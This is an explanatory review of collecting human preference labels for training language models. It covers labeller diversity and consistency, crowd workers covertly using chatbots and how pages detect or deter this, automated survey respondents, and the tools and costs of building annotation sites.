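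Demographic quotas may also capture only a small part of the disagreement between individuals. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people on Prolific to rate the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Labellers' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Even small average differences can change the majority verdict on a borderline prompt. The sample of 100 people is too small to compare countries.

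Despite its breadth, PRISM's sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it had to speak English and use Prolific. Letting people choose their topics made the conversations more natural, but it meant that labellers rarely judged the same responses. Researchers therefore can't easily tell whether ratings differ because people have different tastes or because they saw different responses.

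### Larger and newer datasets

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) addresses some of these limits with Community Alignment, a dataset in which 66% of comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same material. The project also chose candidate responses that differed from each other, because language models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt and labellers cannot show a preference for a kind of answer they never see.

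*PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. PLURAL has about 18,100 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has about 54,000 for India and 32,600 for Brazil, counting only prompts that labellers wrote themselves.

The number of labellers is a poor measure of how many viewpoints a dataset contains. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference had more than four times as many labellers as PRISM, but its labellers followed NVIDIA's guidelines, while PRISM's each applied their own standard.

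### Three roles for a label

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to decide which kind of team a project needs by distinguishing three roles that labellers' judgements can play. In the first, extension, labellers apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. In the second, evidence, labellers help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the third, authority, labellers have some right to decide how the model behaves because they represent the public. The designers then have a reason to follow the verdict even if they think it is mistaken, much as people accept the result of a vote.

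Each role calls for different hiring and different checks.

| Role | Whom to hire | Suitable check | Disagreement between labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers or with each other | Usually error |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement with each other | Usually error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement | Part of what the designers want to learn |
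| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Settled by a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI said it was aligning the models with its researchers' preferences as well as its labellers'. He places Anthropic's 2022 project, which mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, under evidence. PRISM fits the second kind of evidence best. It doesn't give its labellers authority, because no developer had agreed to follow their choices. Kirk and colleagues similarly write that effective participation requires people to be heard as well as asked.

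### How screening can remove the views a team wants

Training labellers to match researchers helps with extension, but it can ruin the labels for the other two roles. Suppose 60% of a community judges outputs by a standard that matches the designers' choices on 65% of comparisons, and the other 40% uses a standard that matches on 80%. If the designers require labellers to match them on at least 75 of 100 test comparisons, about 2% of the first group and 91% of the second will pass. The first group, a majority of the community, then makes up only about 3% of the team.

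A team chosen this way would apply the designers' judgement well, and its inter-labeller agreement would probably look excellent, but its labels would be almost worthless as evidence of what the community thinks. OpenAI's cutoffs were softer and its candidates took other tests too, so the effect on InstructGPT was presumably smaller. But labellers who pass a test like this are then trained, which moves their answers further towards the researchers'.

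The effect on authority is even worse, because representatives have no independent say if designers can dismiss them for disagreeing. Coyne therefore considers extension and authority inconsistent within a single labelling task.

Training labellers conflicts less with gathering evidence when the question is factual. Designers may want labellers to find out whether a medicine's dosage is correct, whatever the designers themselves believe. Training them with worked examples can then improve the evidence, provided the examples' answers are right.

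Unclear instructions can mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's final evaluations asked labellers to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a labeller could take "harmless" to mean harmless according to company policy, their own conscience or their community. OpenAI's detailed guide and chat room must have settled some of these cases, but only by giving labellers OpenAI's answer.

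### Preferences that may not exist

Asking a broader sample helps only if the people in it have preferences to report, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM's data in which a labeller saw the same model give the same response to the same prompt more than once, and gave it scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the labeller had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. These cases are evidence that the problem exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is,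 because the researchers picked them for their differing scores. Some of the labellers may also have been more consistent than they look, because PRISM showed up to four responses together, and a plain greeting might deserve a higher score beside three bad responses than beside three good ones.

PluriHarms offers a better test because the same people rated every prompt. It contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ only in wording. A labeller's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

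To find out whether inconsistency changes majority verdicts, they proceeded as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed.
2. For each labeller and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated how much the labeller's ratings varied.
3. They divided this by the variation expected in random sets of prompts rated by the same person. A low ratio counted as consistent.
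4. They repeatedly drew five labellers and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They did this with all the labellers, with the more consistent half and with the less consistent half.

The abstract reports that 18.6% of verdicts flipped, but the appendix supports a lower figure. It shows flipped verdicts on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half votes, and on 11 when only the less consistent half votes. The abstract's figure may combine the two, which total 28 (18.7%), or it may refer to a smaller set of prompts.

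Chance could account for a good part of the 11%. PluriHarms deliberately favours borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily. Removing a random 50 of 100 labellers would typically move the share who call a prompt harmful by about five percentage points. If those shares were spread evenly from 20% to 80%, about 7% of verdicts would flip. None of the three pools was a random half of the labellers, so the experiment doesn't show how far the 11% exceeds what chance alone would produce.

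The ratio is also a doubtful measure of whether someone has a preference. A labeller who separates a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one gets a higher ratio, and so counts as less consistent, than an otherwise similar labeller who rates both at 90. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. It could equally mean that people who condemn everything in a theme get lower ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether removing inconsistent labellers produces a better reward model.

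Their practical advice is sound regardless. They recommend showing labellers 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and giving each labeller at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

This advice is much easier to follow with a small team than with a broad sample. A labeller who judges 2,000 items gets 100 repeats at a rate of 5%. PRISM's labellers rated about 46 responses each, so 15 repeats would have taken up a third of their work. A study like PRISM can estimate how consistent its labellers are as a group, but it provides very little evidence about any one of them.

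### The case for training labellers anyway

Defenders of calibration, the practice of training labellers to match researchers, can cite these findings. If many people have no settled preference, a large untrained sample will partly record which words or neighbouring response happened to catch their attention. A trained team at least applies a standard that the developer can write down and outsiders can criticise. However, that standard is still not a public preference, so people will argue instead about who wrote it.

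For some questions, the designers are a reasonable choice. Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in its model's tone, and that extension leaves the developer clearly responsible for harmful outputs. He recommends extension for style, evidence for facts and for what people find offensive, and authority for political controversies. Combining these approaches would cost more than collecting a single set of labels, and someone would still have to decide what to do when the answers conflict.

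Labellers can also be calibrated to a standard that the researchers did not choose. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, selected to represent the public, chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Trained labellers could apply the principles instead. They would learn to match the group's decisions rather than the researchers', and their agreement would be measured against the group. Forty well-managed people might then be enough for most of the labelling, provided the group that set the standard was much broader.

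## Workers who use AI, and what a custom page can do about it

A developer who pays for human preferences expects people to do the judging, whether they apply their own standard or one that researchers have taught them. A labeller who copies both outputs into a chatbot and clicks the one it recommends is supplying the chatbot's choice instead, which the developer could have got directly for much less money. Google DeepMind did something similar openly when it used a reward model instead of people to choose, but hidden chatbot use does damage because the developer mistakes the chatbot's choices for human ones.

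Labels from a chatbot can bias the results in one direction, because labellers who ask the same chatbot will tend to get the same answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer output A and the chatbot always prefers B. If 1% of the labels come from the chatbot, A's share drops only to 79%. If a third do, it drops to 53%, and if more than 37.5% do, B wins. If the chatbot always prefers A instead, nothing looks wrong. With a third of the labels coming from the chatbot, agreement between labellers rises from 68% to 77%, but the share of labels favouring B falls from 20% to 13%, so the minority is underrepresented.

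### How little a click shows

Written answers contain clues to AI use, such as vocabulary, length and similarity to other people's answers, but a choice between A and B looks the same whether the labeller read both outputs carefully, guessed or asked a chatbot. Check items, which Scale AI used in 2019 to catch careless freelancers, are little help because a chatbot will usually pass any item easy enough to have an agreed answer.

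A team with hundreds of labels from one person could check for AI use by comparing them with the choices of well-known chatbots. If most labellers match a chatbot on 70% of comparisons and one matches it on 95 out of 100, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But that labeller may share the chatbot's taste, and the check may miss someone who uses a different chatbot. The check is plausible but untested, and most of the evidence about AI use comes from tasks with written answers.

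### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. In June 2023 they collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

An existing AI detector recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own. Its training data included summaries written by people for a 2019 study and 320 written by ChatGPT. In tests it was right 97–99% of the time. It gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability. The sample was small, and the confidence intervals for these two estimates of AI use together run from 20% to 61%.

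The page also recorded typing and pasting, which the detector did not use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. They pasted something into the other 41, but pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use because many workers were reusing phrases from the abstract. Pasted text that barely overlapped with the abstract was more suspicious. The detector classed 10 of the 13 summaries containing such text as AI-written at the stricter threshold.

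### Asking workers not to use AI, and making copying harder

The next experiment, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested whether changing the page would reduce AI use. The researchers moved the task to Prolific in July 2023 and first gave it to 168 workers without mentioning AI. They estimated that 33–35% of the summaries were AI-written.

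They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the page. Some workers saw an indirect request to summarise the abstract in their own words. Others saw a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI, and a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The page showed the abstract as ordinary text, showed it as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries.

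| Request | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each version had only about 80 workers, so averages across rows and columns are more reliable than single cells. Averaged over the three kinds of request, the share of AI-written summaries was 26.7% on the ordinary page, 19.1% with the image and 19.7% with copying blocked. Averaged over the three kinds of page, the direct request reduced the share from 24.4% to 18.6%, and the indirect request reduced it to 22.5%. The direct request therefore worked nearly as well as a change to the interface, and it takes only one sentence. With both, about one summary in six was still AI-written.

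The measures had side effects. Among summaries that the detector classed as human, those written after a direct request kept a smaller share of the abstract's essential keywords, by about six percentage points, possibly because the detector had missed some good AI-assisted summaries on the other pages. AI-written summaries kept 40% of the keywords and human ones 31%, so a team that selected summaries by keywords kept would have favoured the AI-written ones. The AI-written summaries were also much more alike, which is a serious flaw in data meant to record how people differ.

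Blocking copying also removes evidence, because a page can't log pasting that it prevents. Asking workers afterwards does not replace this evidence. Of 31 workers who showed near-certain signs of using AI, only 11 admitted it, although the researchers had promised no penalty for doing so.

On a preference page, these hurdles would make honest work harder. A labeller who can't copy text can't easily run a piece of code or paste a claim into a search engine, and Anthropic's 2022 instructions asked labellers to check facts. A screen reader can't read an image of text in the usual way. Showing text as an image is probably also a weaker hurdle than in 2023, because common chatbots now accept pictures.

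### A retest with a realistic survey

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) hosted a survey about drones and privacy on their university's server, which let them record what respondents typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when someone had copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, had pasted something into every written answer, or had admitted using AI. In summer 2025 they suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%), though nobody knows how many of these suspicions were right.

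The number of workers using AI on Prolific fell from four to none when a request not to use it was added, but a difference that small could be chance. Xu and Malkin tested the ban on copying only on Mechanical Turk. Of the 51 people who saw the page with the ban, 29% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% sent back no typing records, which suggests that they had changed or switched off the page's scripts. At least 27% may still have used AI. The ban probably reduced AI use, but many of these workers would not write a proper answer without AI.

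The warning signs that worked best depended on text that workers put into the page, so they would miss a labeller who asks a chatbot about two outputs and then clicks A without pasting anything. The page can still log that the labeller copied the outputs or switched to another window, but switching is a weak sign. Xu and Malkin report that frequent switching predicted their suspicions with 80% accuracy, but they suspected only 46 of the 199 people in that analysis, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been 77% accurate.

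A custom site could ask for a sentence explaining each choice, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference. This gives the team text to inspect, but it takes time, and labellers who dislike writing may be tempted to use a chatbot. No experiment cited here compared preference labels with and without such explanations.

### Respondents with no person behind them

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that completes whole surveys without human help. It answers as an invented person with a given age, education and income, and keeps its answers consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. A program like this would be especially harmful in a study like PRISM, which examines how preferences vary with background, because the backgrounds would be fictional too.

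Westwood showed what such a program can do, but researchers disagree about how many people use one. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, reported that several of 39 Prolific participants had reaction times resembling simulated ones. They had based the simulation on the averages and spread of the real data, so the resemblance is weak evidence that those participants used a program. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that these warnings were overstated and treated separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

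Direct comparisons of marketplaces have since found large differences.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using AI for written answers | 84% | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests for automated respondents | 41% | 6% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Respondents identified as automated | 11–16% | 1% or less |

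Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to people on seven platforms and to 211 people in person. In person, 2.4% failed, not significantly different from the 6% who failed on Prolific. Failure rates on five other platforms ranged from 9% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues recruited their Mechanical Turk workers through another company, CloudResearch.

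*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The automated responses it found looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models, and differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise the company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Zhang and colleagues' results also show a gap between the two marketplaces in the same direction.

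The percentages for Mechanical Turk differ partly because the studies counted different things. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answers may fail Zhang and colleagues' tests but is not an automated respondent. The figures are useful mainly for judging data that teams have already collected on Mechanical Turk.

The cost of running an AI program currently offers some protection. One program in Zhang and colleagues' study escaped detection in every test it attempted, but its designer knew all the tests in advance. It took almost three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run, in a survey that paid $1. That cost would not deter anyone from automating the code comparisons for which Snorkel AI's engineers reported earning $280 each.

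### What workers' own chat histories show

The best evidence on ordinary AI use comes from workers who shared their ChatGPT histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the histories of 408 Prolific workers to the times of 712,930 tasks they started between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. It agreed with a human judge at a kappa of 0.76 on a sample of 100 tasks.

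Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one task, but it had contributed to only 1% of their tasks. The 2023 estimates of about a third came from a task that suits a chatbot unusually well. The 1% is also uncertain, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure, and most also used other chatbots, whose use the researchers couldn't see.

About half of the affected tasks involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer. People evidently ask ChatGPT which option to pick, so preference labelling is vulnerable even though it involves no writing. Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many of all the tasks had fixed-format answers, so the rate for preference comparisons could be above or below 1%.

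Twenty-one workers, 5% of the sample, produced 64% of the affected tasks. Without them, the rate of affected tasks would have been 0.4%. Checking a worker's whole record is therefore more promising than checking each answer, if a team can identify such workers early enough.

### Identity checks and long acquaintance

Prolific released a check for AI-written text in May 2025, according to its *Authenticity checks*, and later added one for automated respondents. The first covers only open-ended questions. A labeller who asks a chatbot in another window and then clicks a button may pass both checks, because a real person is using the page.

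Prolific's identity checks have the same limit, because they establish who opened the account but not who or what makes the choice. The low rates of automation on Prolific suggest that its admission procedure helps, but the platforms also differ in pay, rules and workers, and no experiment has varied the identity checks alone. Someone else can also take over an account. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale, and suspected bots that turned out to be people abroad with little English.

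Customers also rarely penalise AI use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, they paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted tasks they approved or rejected, including all 60 whose instructions clearly banned AI. A worker's approval rating is therefore almost useless for telling whether that person uses a chatbot.

Working with the same labellers for months should in principle help reduce AI use. Researchers can discuss individual choices with them, notice a sudden change in speed or taste, and pay by the hour so that they earn nothing extra by hurrying. But nobody has tested whether it does. OpenAI's 2020 team and Anthropic's 2022 team did their work before ChatGPT was released, so their good conduct isn't evidence either way. Cox reported in 2026 that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI, so managed labelling projects have the problem too, though some of those projects are very large.

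On a small team, one person who uses AI also affects a larger share of the data. About 20 labellers produced 80% of Anthropic's early data, or about 4% each on average. If one of them had used a chatbot to do the work, the share of affected labels would have been about four times the rate that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific.

Of these defences, only page-level measures have been tested in a randomised experiment, and that experiment concerned summaries. For preference labels, a direct request not to use AI is the easiest measure to justify, and it may also stop some automated respondents. Xu and Malkin ran three commercial AI agents through their survey, 30 times each per version of the page. The agents completed 38 of 90 runs on the ordinary page, but only 7 of 90 when the page asked for unaided human answers.

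### What monitoring costs labellers

Xu and Malkin's page recorded typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses. They told respondents beforehand, and they acknowledge that collecting unnecessary data raises privacy concerns. This recording intrudes more on someone who labels all day for months than on someone who takes a five-minute survey. It would capture every break the labeller took and any private message they pasted by mistake. Xu and Malkin regard recording the whole screen as a last resort.

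A custom site could collect less data by checking within the labeller's browser whether pasted text came from the page, then storing only the result and the number of words. Google's 2023 pilot suggested using records of changed choices to find uncertain labels, but labellers may reasonably object if a team later uses those records to accuse them.

Checks for AI use also flag honest people. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have wanted a dictionary or a translation. Zhang and colleagues discarded several tests because more than 16% of the people they tested in person failed them.

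When few respondents use AI, even good tests can flag more honest people than AI users. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are automated and the tests catch all ten. If 2.4% of the rest also fail, as in Zhang and colleagues' in-person group, the tests will flag about 24 honest people, and about seven in ten flags will be wrong. If 30% of respondents are automated, only about one in twenty flags will be wrong.

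Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected. A labelling team could also pay everyone, leave the doubtful labels out of training, and ask the labeller what happened before deciding whether to keep working with that person. On a marketplace, where rejections hurt a worker's reputation, a team should have stronger evidence than a test score before rejecting work.

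## Configurable annotation software and the cost of building

A team that wants to log pasted text, or hide a prompt until the labeller has read the answers, will soon need more than a marketplace template. It can use configurable annotation software instead of writing a whole website. This software comes with the usual parts, such as buttons, sliders, accounts and a database. The team describes the screen it wants in a settings file and writes code only for what those parts can't do.

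### CROWDAQ

Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with CROWDAQ*, describe a system they built because they were spending most of their time fixing labelling pages and weeding out unqualified workers by hand. A CROWDAQ project has four parts:

1. Instructions, which can include pictures and video.
2. A tutorial of multiple-choice questions with the answers provided.
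3. An exam of similar questions without the answers. Labellers get a random selection and a limited number of attempts, and learn only how many mistakes they made and whether they passed.
4. The task itself.

The team defines the screen in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Labellers can pick an option, select a passage or type text. One question can depend on the response to another, so a preference project could ask what kind of error an answer contains only after a labeller has marked it as wrong.

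Some designs from earlier projects would not fit configurable software. CROWDAQ keeps the material labellers read on the screen throughout a task, while OpenAI's 2020 website hid the Reddit post until the labeller had interpreted the summaries. A team could write a new component to hide the post, but would then need a programmer again.

Ning and colleagues separated the exam from the task because other platforms used the same format for both, which made it impossible to grade exams automatically when the task involved writing. Preference comparisons are already multiple choice, so a preference project gains less from the separation, but it still needs an exam. One CROWDAQ user ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk without an exam, asking people to judge whether sentences were acceptable, and found that over 66% of them were "bad actors". Ning and colleagues don't explain how the user identified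 these people, or how good the labels were once the exam had excluded them.

A small change in the pass mark can let through many more people who guess. In CROWDAQ's worked example, each attempt contains 10 questions from a pool of 20, and labellers have three attempts to score above 80%, which means at least nine right answers. If every question has two options, about 3% of people who guess will pass. If eight right answers are enough, about 16% will.

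Preference projects also have to decide what the exam should test. It can test whether labellers understand the instructions, such as when to press the tie button. Asking them which answer is better tests whether they agree with whoever wrote the exam, which would have defeated the purpose of a project like PRISM.

CROWDAQ could send both the exam and the task to Mechanical Turk. That connection is useless now that Mechanical Turk has closed, but in-house labellers can use a CROWDAQ site directly.

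### Open-source tools in 2026

Potato, which a team runs on its own server, has a ready-made screen for preference comparisons. According to Potato's *Pairwise Comparison Annotation*, labellers can click one of two tiles, with an optional "No preference" button, or move a slider between the two outputs. The slider starts at zero by default, which also means "equal", so a team should check how Potato records a slider that nobody has moved. The team can ask several questions about each pair, such as which answer is more fluent and which is better overall, and can shuffle the left and right outputs when it prepares the data file.

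Potato's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists training phases, measures of agreement, a connection to Prolific and different questions for different groups of labellers. The developers report that a project with 50,000 items starts in about six seconds and uses 365 megabytes of memory, so even a small server should be enough. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) adds live conversations with AI systems, which brings it closer to Anthropic's 2022 interface, though a team would have to test whether settings alone can make the chosen reply continue the conversation. Potato's developers are still working on the software. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, recorded a code change in March 2026, and the paper on version 2.0 appeared in July.

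Label Studio has paid editions and a free one that teams can host themselves, according to Humans in the Loop, a labelling company. Its maker, HumanSignal, promotes it for preference ranking. Label Studio's *Should you run RLHF in-house or bring in a partner?* advises teams to test labellers before they start, mix in check items, monitor agreement continuously and give one named person the authority to stop the work. When a bug reversed the reward at OpenAI one night in 2019, no one with that authority was awake. The advice is reasonable, but HumanSignal also sells labelling services. It claims, without naming a source, that marketplace labellers can make up to ten times as many errors as managed in-house teams.

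Argilla collects data for preference training and other uses, and lets a team load items and build datasets from Python, according to SourcePulse's *argilla by argilla-io*. It is free for commercial use. Ecosyste.ms recorded a code change on May 5, 2025, but that record dates from the same month, so a team considering Argilla in 2026 would need to check for newer releases to see whether it is still maintained.

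A team using any of these tools still has to generate the outputs, pair them and move the labels into its training system. Unusual interfaces, such as DxHF's display of linked claims, would probably also need custom code.

### Purpose-built platforms

Some teams still write their own sites. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), about citizens' contributions to public consultations, used a custom site built with standard web frameworks. Labellers logged in with a personal code, completed three examples with explanations before starting, and could report unsuitable texts or revise old answers. Potato already offers accounts and training phases. The *AISPA* (2026) project built a site where people accepted, changed or rejected labels proposed by a language model. Neither project collected preference comparisons.

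Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a platform built specifically for preferences. It collects judgements of answers from the AI search service of RedNote, a Chinese social media site:

1. The labeller sees a user's question, several candidate answers, the posts the search found and the model's analysis of what the user wanted.
2. They score each answer separately on fixed constraints, including factual accuracy, safety and format.
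3. They compare the answers side by side and rank them by overall quality.

BeaverTails had also separated constraints from preferences. However, the order in which annotators judge the two may affect the result. Someone who has just marked a factual error will probably give it more weight in the comparison than someone who compares the answers first.

Wu and colleagues also divide their labellers into two groups. One sees only the question and the answer, while the other also sees the reasoning and citations of the AI judge that scores answers for training. Seeing the judge's reasoning can help labellers notice a subtle falsehood, but can also lead them to accept the judge's opinion. When the groups' scores differ, senior experts decide. Comparing the scores could measure how much AI assistance influences labellers, which the DxHF experiment did not test, but Wu and colleagues don't report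 how often the groups disagreed.

In training, the reward is a constraint score multiplied by a quality score, so good style should not make up for a false claim. The constraint score is a geometric mean, slightly adjusted so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole reward to zero. This adjustment makes the constraints fairly lenient, although Wu and colleagues call them "non-negotiable". If all nine constraints they list enter the formula, an answer that fails one completely and passes the other eight still keeps 60% of its reward. With a quality score of 0.9, it would get 0.54, more than an answer that passes all nine with a quality score of 0.5.

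The finished reward system matched people's rankings on about 86% of 2,800 pairs, compared with 72% for the better of two alternatives. This result compares automatic scoring methods, so it provides no evidence that the labelling platform was better than a simpler one. Wu and colleagues don't report what the platform cost. Potato could probably have supplied the ratings, the comparison and the separate groups, but RedNote would still have needed code to import questions and search results from its own systems.

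### Work that the marketplace used to do

How much extra work a team takes on depends on where its labellers come from.

| Job | Custom site with Prolific labellers | Custom site with the team's own labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and backups | Team | Team |
| Fixing bugs | Team | Team |
| Accounts | Prolific ID | Team |
| Recruitment and identity checks | Prolific | Team |
| Payments | Prolific | Team |
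| Support | Team, through Prolific's messages | Team |
| Data protection | Team for labels, Prolific for identities | Team |

One command starts the CROWDAQ software, but using it with Mechanical Turk also required a web address and a security certificate. A team that hosts its own site can keep confidential prompts and outputs off a vendor's servers. But it then has to protect the labels itself, along with annotators' names and bank details if it pays them directly.

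Bugs can cost workers money. Prolific doesn't charge customers when a worker returns a task or runs out of time, so if a team's page freezes halfway through, the worker may earn nothing unless the team arranges to pay them.

Prolific's standard fee also includes screening filters and representative samples. A team that recruits independently has to replace these if it wants labels from a particular population.

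### Reusing the same screen

Kern and colleagues found that the layout of a form affects the labels, so anyone repeating a study needs the original screen as well as the original questions. Configurable software makes the screen fairly easy to reuse. A CROWDAQ user can download the instructions, exam and task from an earlier project, and use the same exam to recruit new labellers. Potato has a public collection of project settings for the same purpose. A custom site can also be reused if the team publishes its code, as *The GDN-CC Dataset* did, but someone else has to get that code running, perhaps years later.

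A study run on a marketplace may not stay repeatable either. In July 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would stop taking new customers but existing ones could continue, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that Amazon announced the full closure a month later, and that some insurance and travel firms were rushing to find a replacement. A team with saved settings can recreate its old screen on another site, but the workers there may be quite different.

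### When building pays

Building has a fixed cost F. If each usable label then costs s less than before, the team recovers its money after F/s usable labels. The cost of a usable label is

cost per usable label = (pay + fee or running costs) / (1 − share discarded)

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee of 42.857% on top of pay for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits, and recommends paying at least $12 an hour. If a comparison takes three minutes, a labeller paid $12 an hour earns $0.60 and a company pays $0.857, including the fee. This example also assumes that the company discards 20% of its labels, that building a site costs $20,000, and that recruiting, paying and supporting its own labellers would cost $0.15 per label.

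| Arrangement | Paid per label | Share discarded | Cost per usable label | Saving | Usable labels to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific with a template | $0.857 | 20% | $1.071 | | |
| Custom site, Prolific labellers, same discards | $0.857 | 20% | $1.071 | $0 | Never |
| Custom site, Prolific labellers, fewer discards | $0.857 | 10% | $0.952 | $0.119 | 168,000 |
| Custom site, own labellers, same discards | $0.75 | 20% | $0.938 | $0.134 | 149,000 |
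| Custom site, own labellers, fewer discards | $0.75 | 10% | $0.833 | $0.238 | 84,000 |

A custom site doesn't reduce Prolific's fee, so a team that still recruits labellers there saves money only if the site speeds up the work or improves the labels so that fewer are discarded. Otherwise the team never recovers the $20,000, and hosting costs add to the loss.

Even if discards fall by half, from 20% to 10%, repaying the cost takes 168,000 usable labels, slightly more than the roughly 162,000 comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022. OpenAI's 2020 project had about 65,000. Maintenance at $1,000 a month for a year would raise the break-even point to 269,000 labels.

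A project with worse labels has more to gain from the site. Cutting the share of discarded labels from 50% to 40% saves $0.286 per usable label, so the site pays for itself after 70,000 usable labels. Low-confidence labels can still help a reward model, as they did at OpenAI in 2020, so the team should count a label as discarded only if it is better off without it, such as one from a person who guesses or uses a chatbot.

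Leaving a marketplace saves money only if its fee is higher than the cost of doing the same work yourself. A university on Prolific would pay $0.80 per label in this example, so managing its own labellers would save $0.05 per label before discards. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists the fees for its marketplace, Connect, as 40% for standard customers and 25% for academic ones. At the academic rate a label costs $0.75, the same as the assumed cost of managing labellers directly, so leaving would save nothing.

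Mechanical Turk was cheaper still for most labelling. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, its last fee was 20%, with another 20% on the reward if ten or more people did the same task. A label would have cost $0.72 at the basic rate and $0.84 at the higher rate, compared with $0.75 for the team's own labellers.

### Better labels and cheaper code

The table treats every usable label as equally valuable, so it omits the best reason to build a site, which is to get more information from each label. In the DxHF experiment, labels from the new screen carried roughly twice as much information as those from the plain one, if the measured gain was real. The company could then get the same information from half as many labels. Even after paying for an extra 18 seconds per comparison, it would recover $20,000 after replacing about 41,000 ordinary labels. This would save much more than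 halving discards.

A custom site also has to justify its extra cost over configurable software. Suppose a team could discard half as many labels by adding an exam in Potato, at an assumed cost of $2,000. The team would recover that cost after 16,800 usable labels. Spending another $18,000 on a custom site would make sense only if the site did something useful that Potato could not.

AI coding tools have presumably made custom sites cheaper to build, but there is little evidence of how much. HumanSignal advertises that customers of Label Studio's paid edition can "vibe code" any labelling interface by describing it to an AI system that writes the code, but it gives no figures for build time, cost or bugs. A fair test would compare similar teams building the same labelling site with and without such tools, and would include the time they spend fixing it afterwards.

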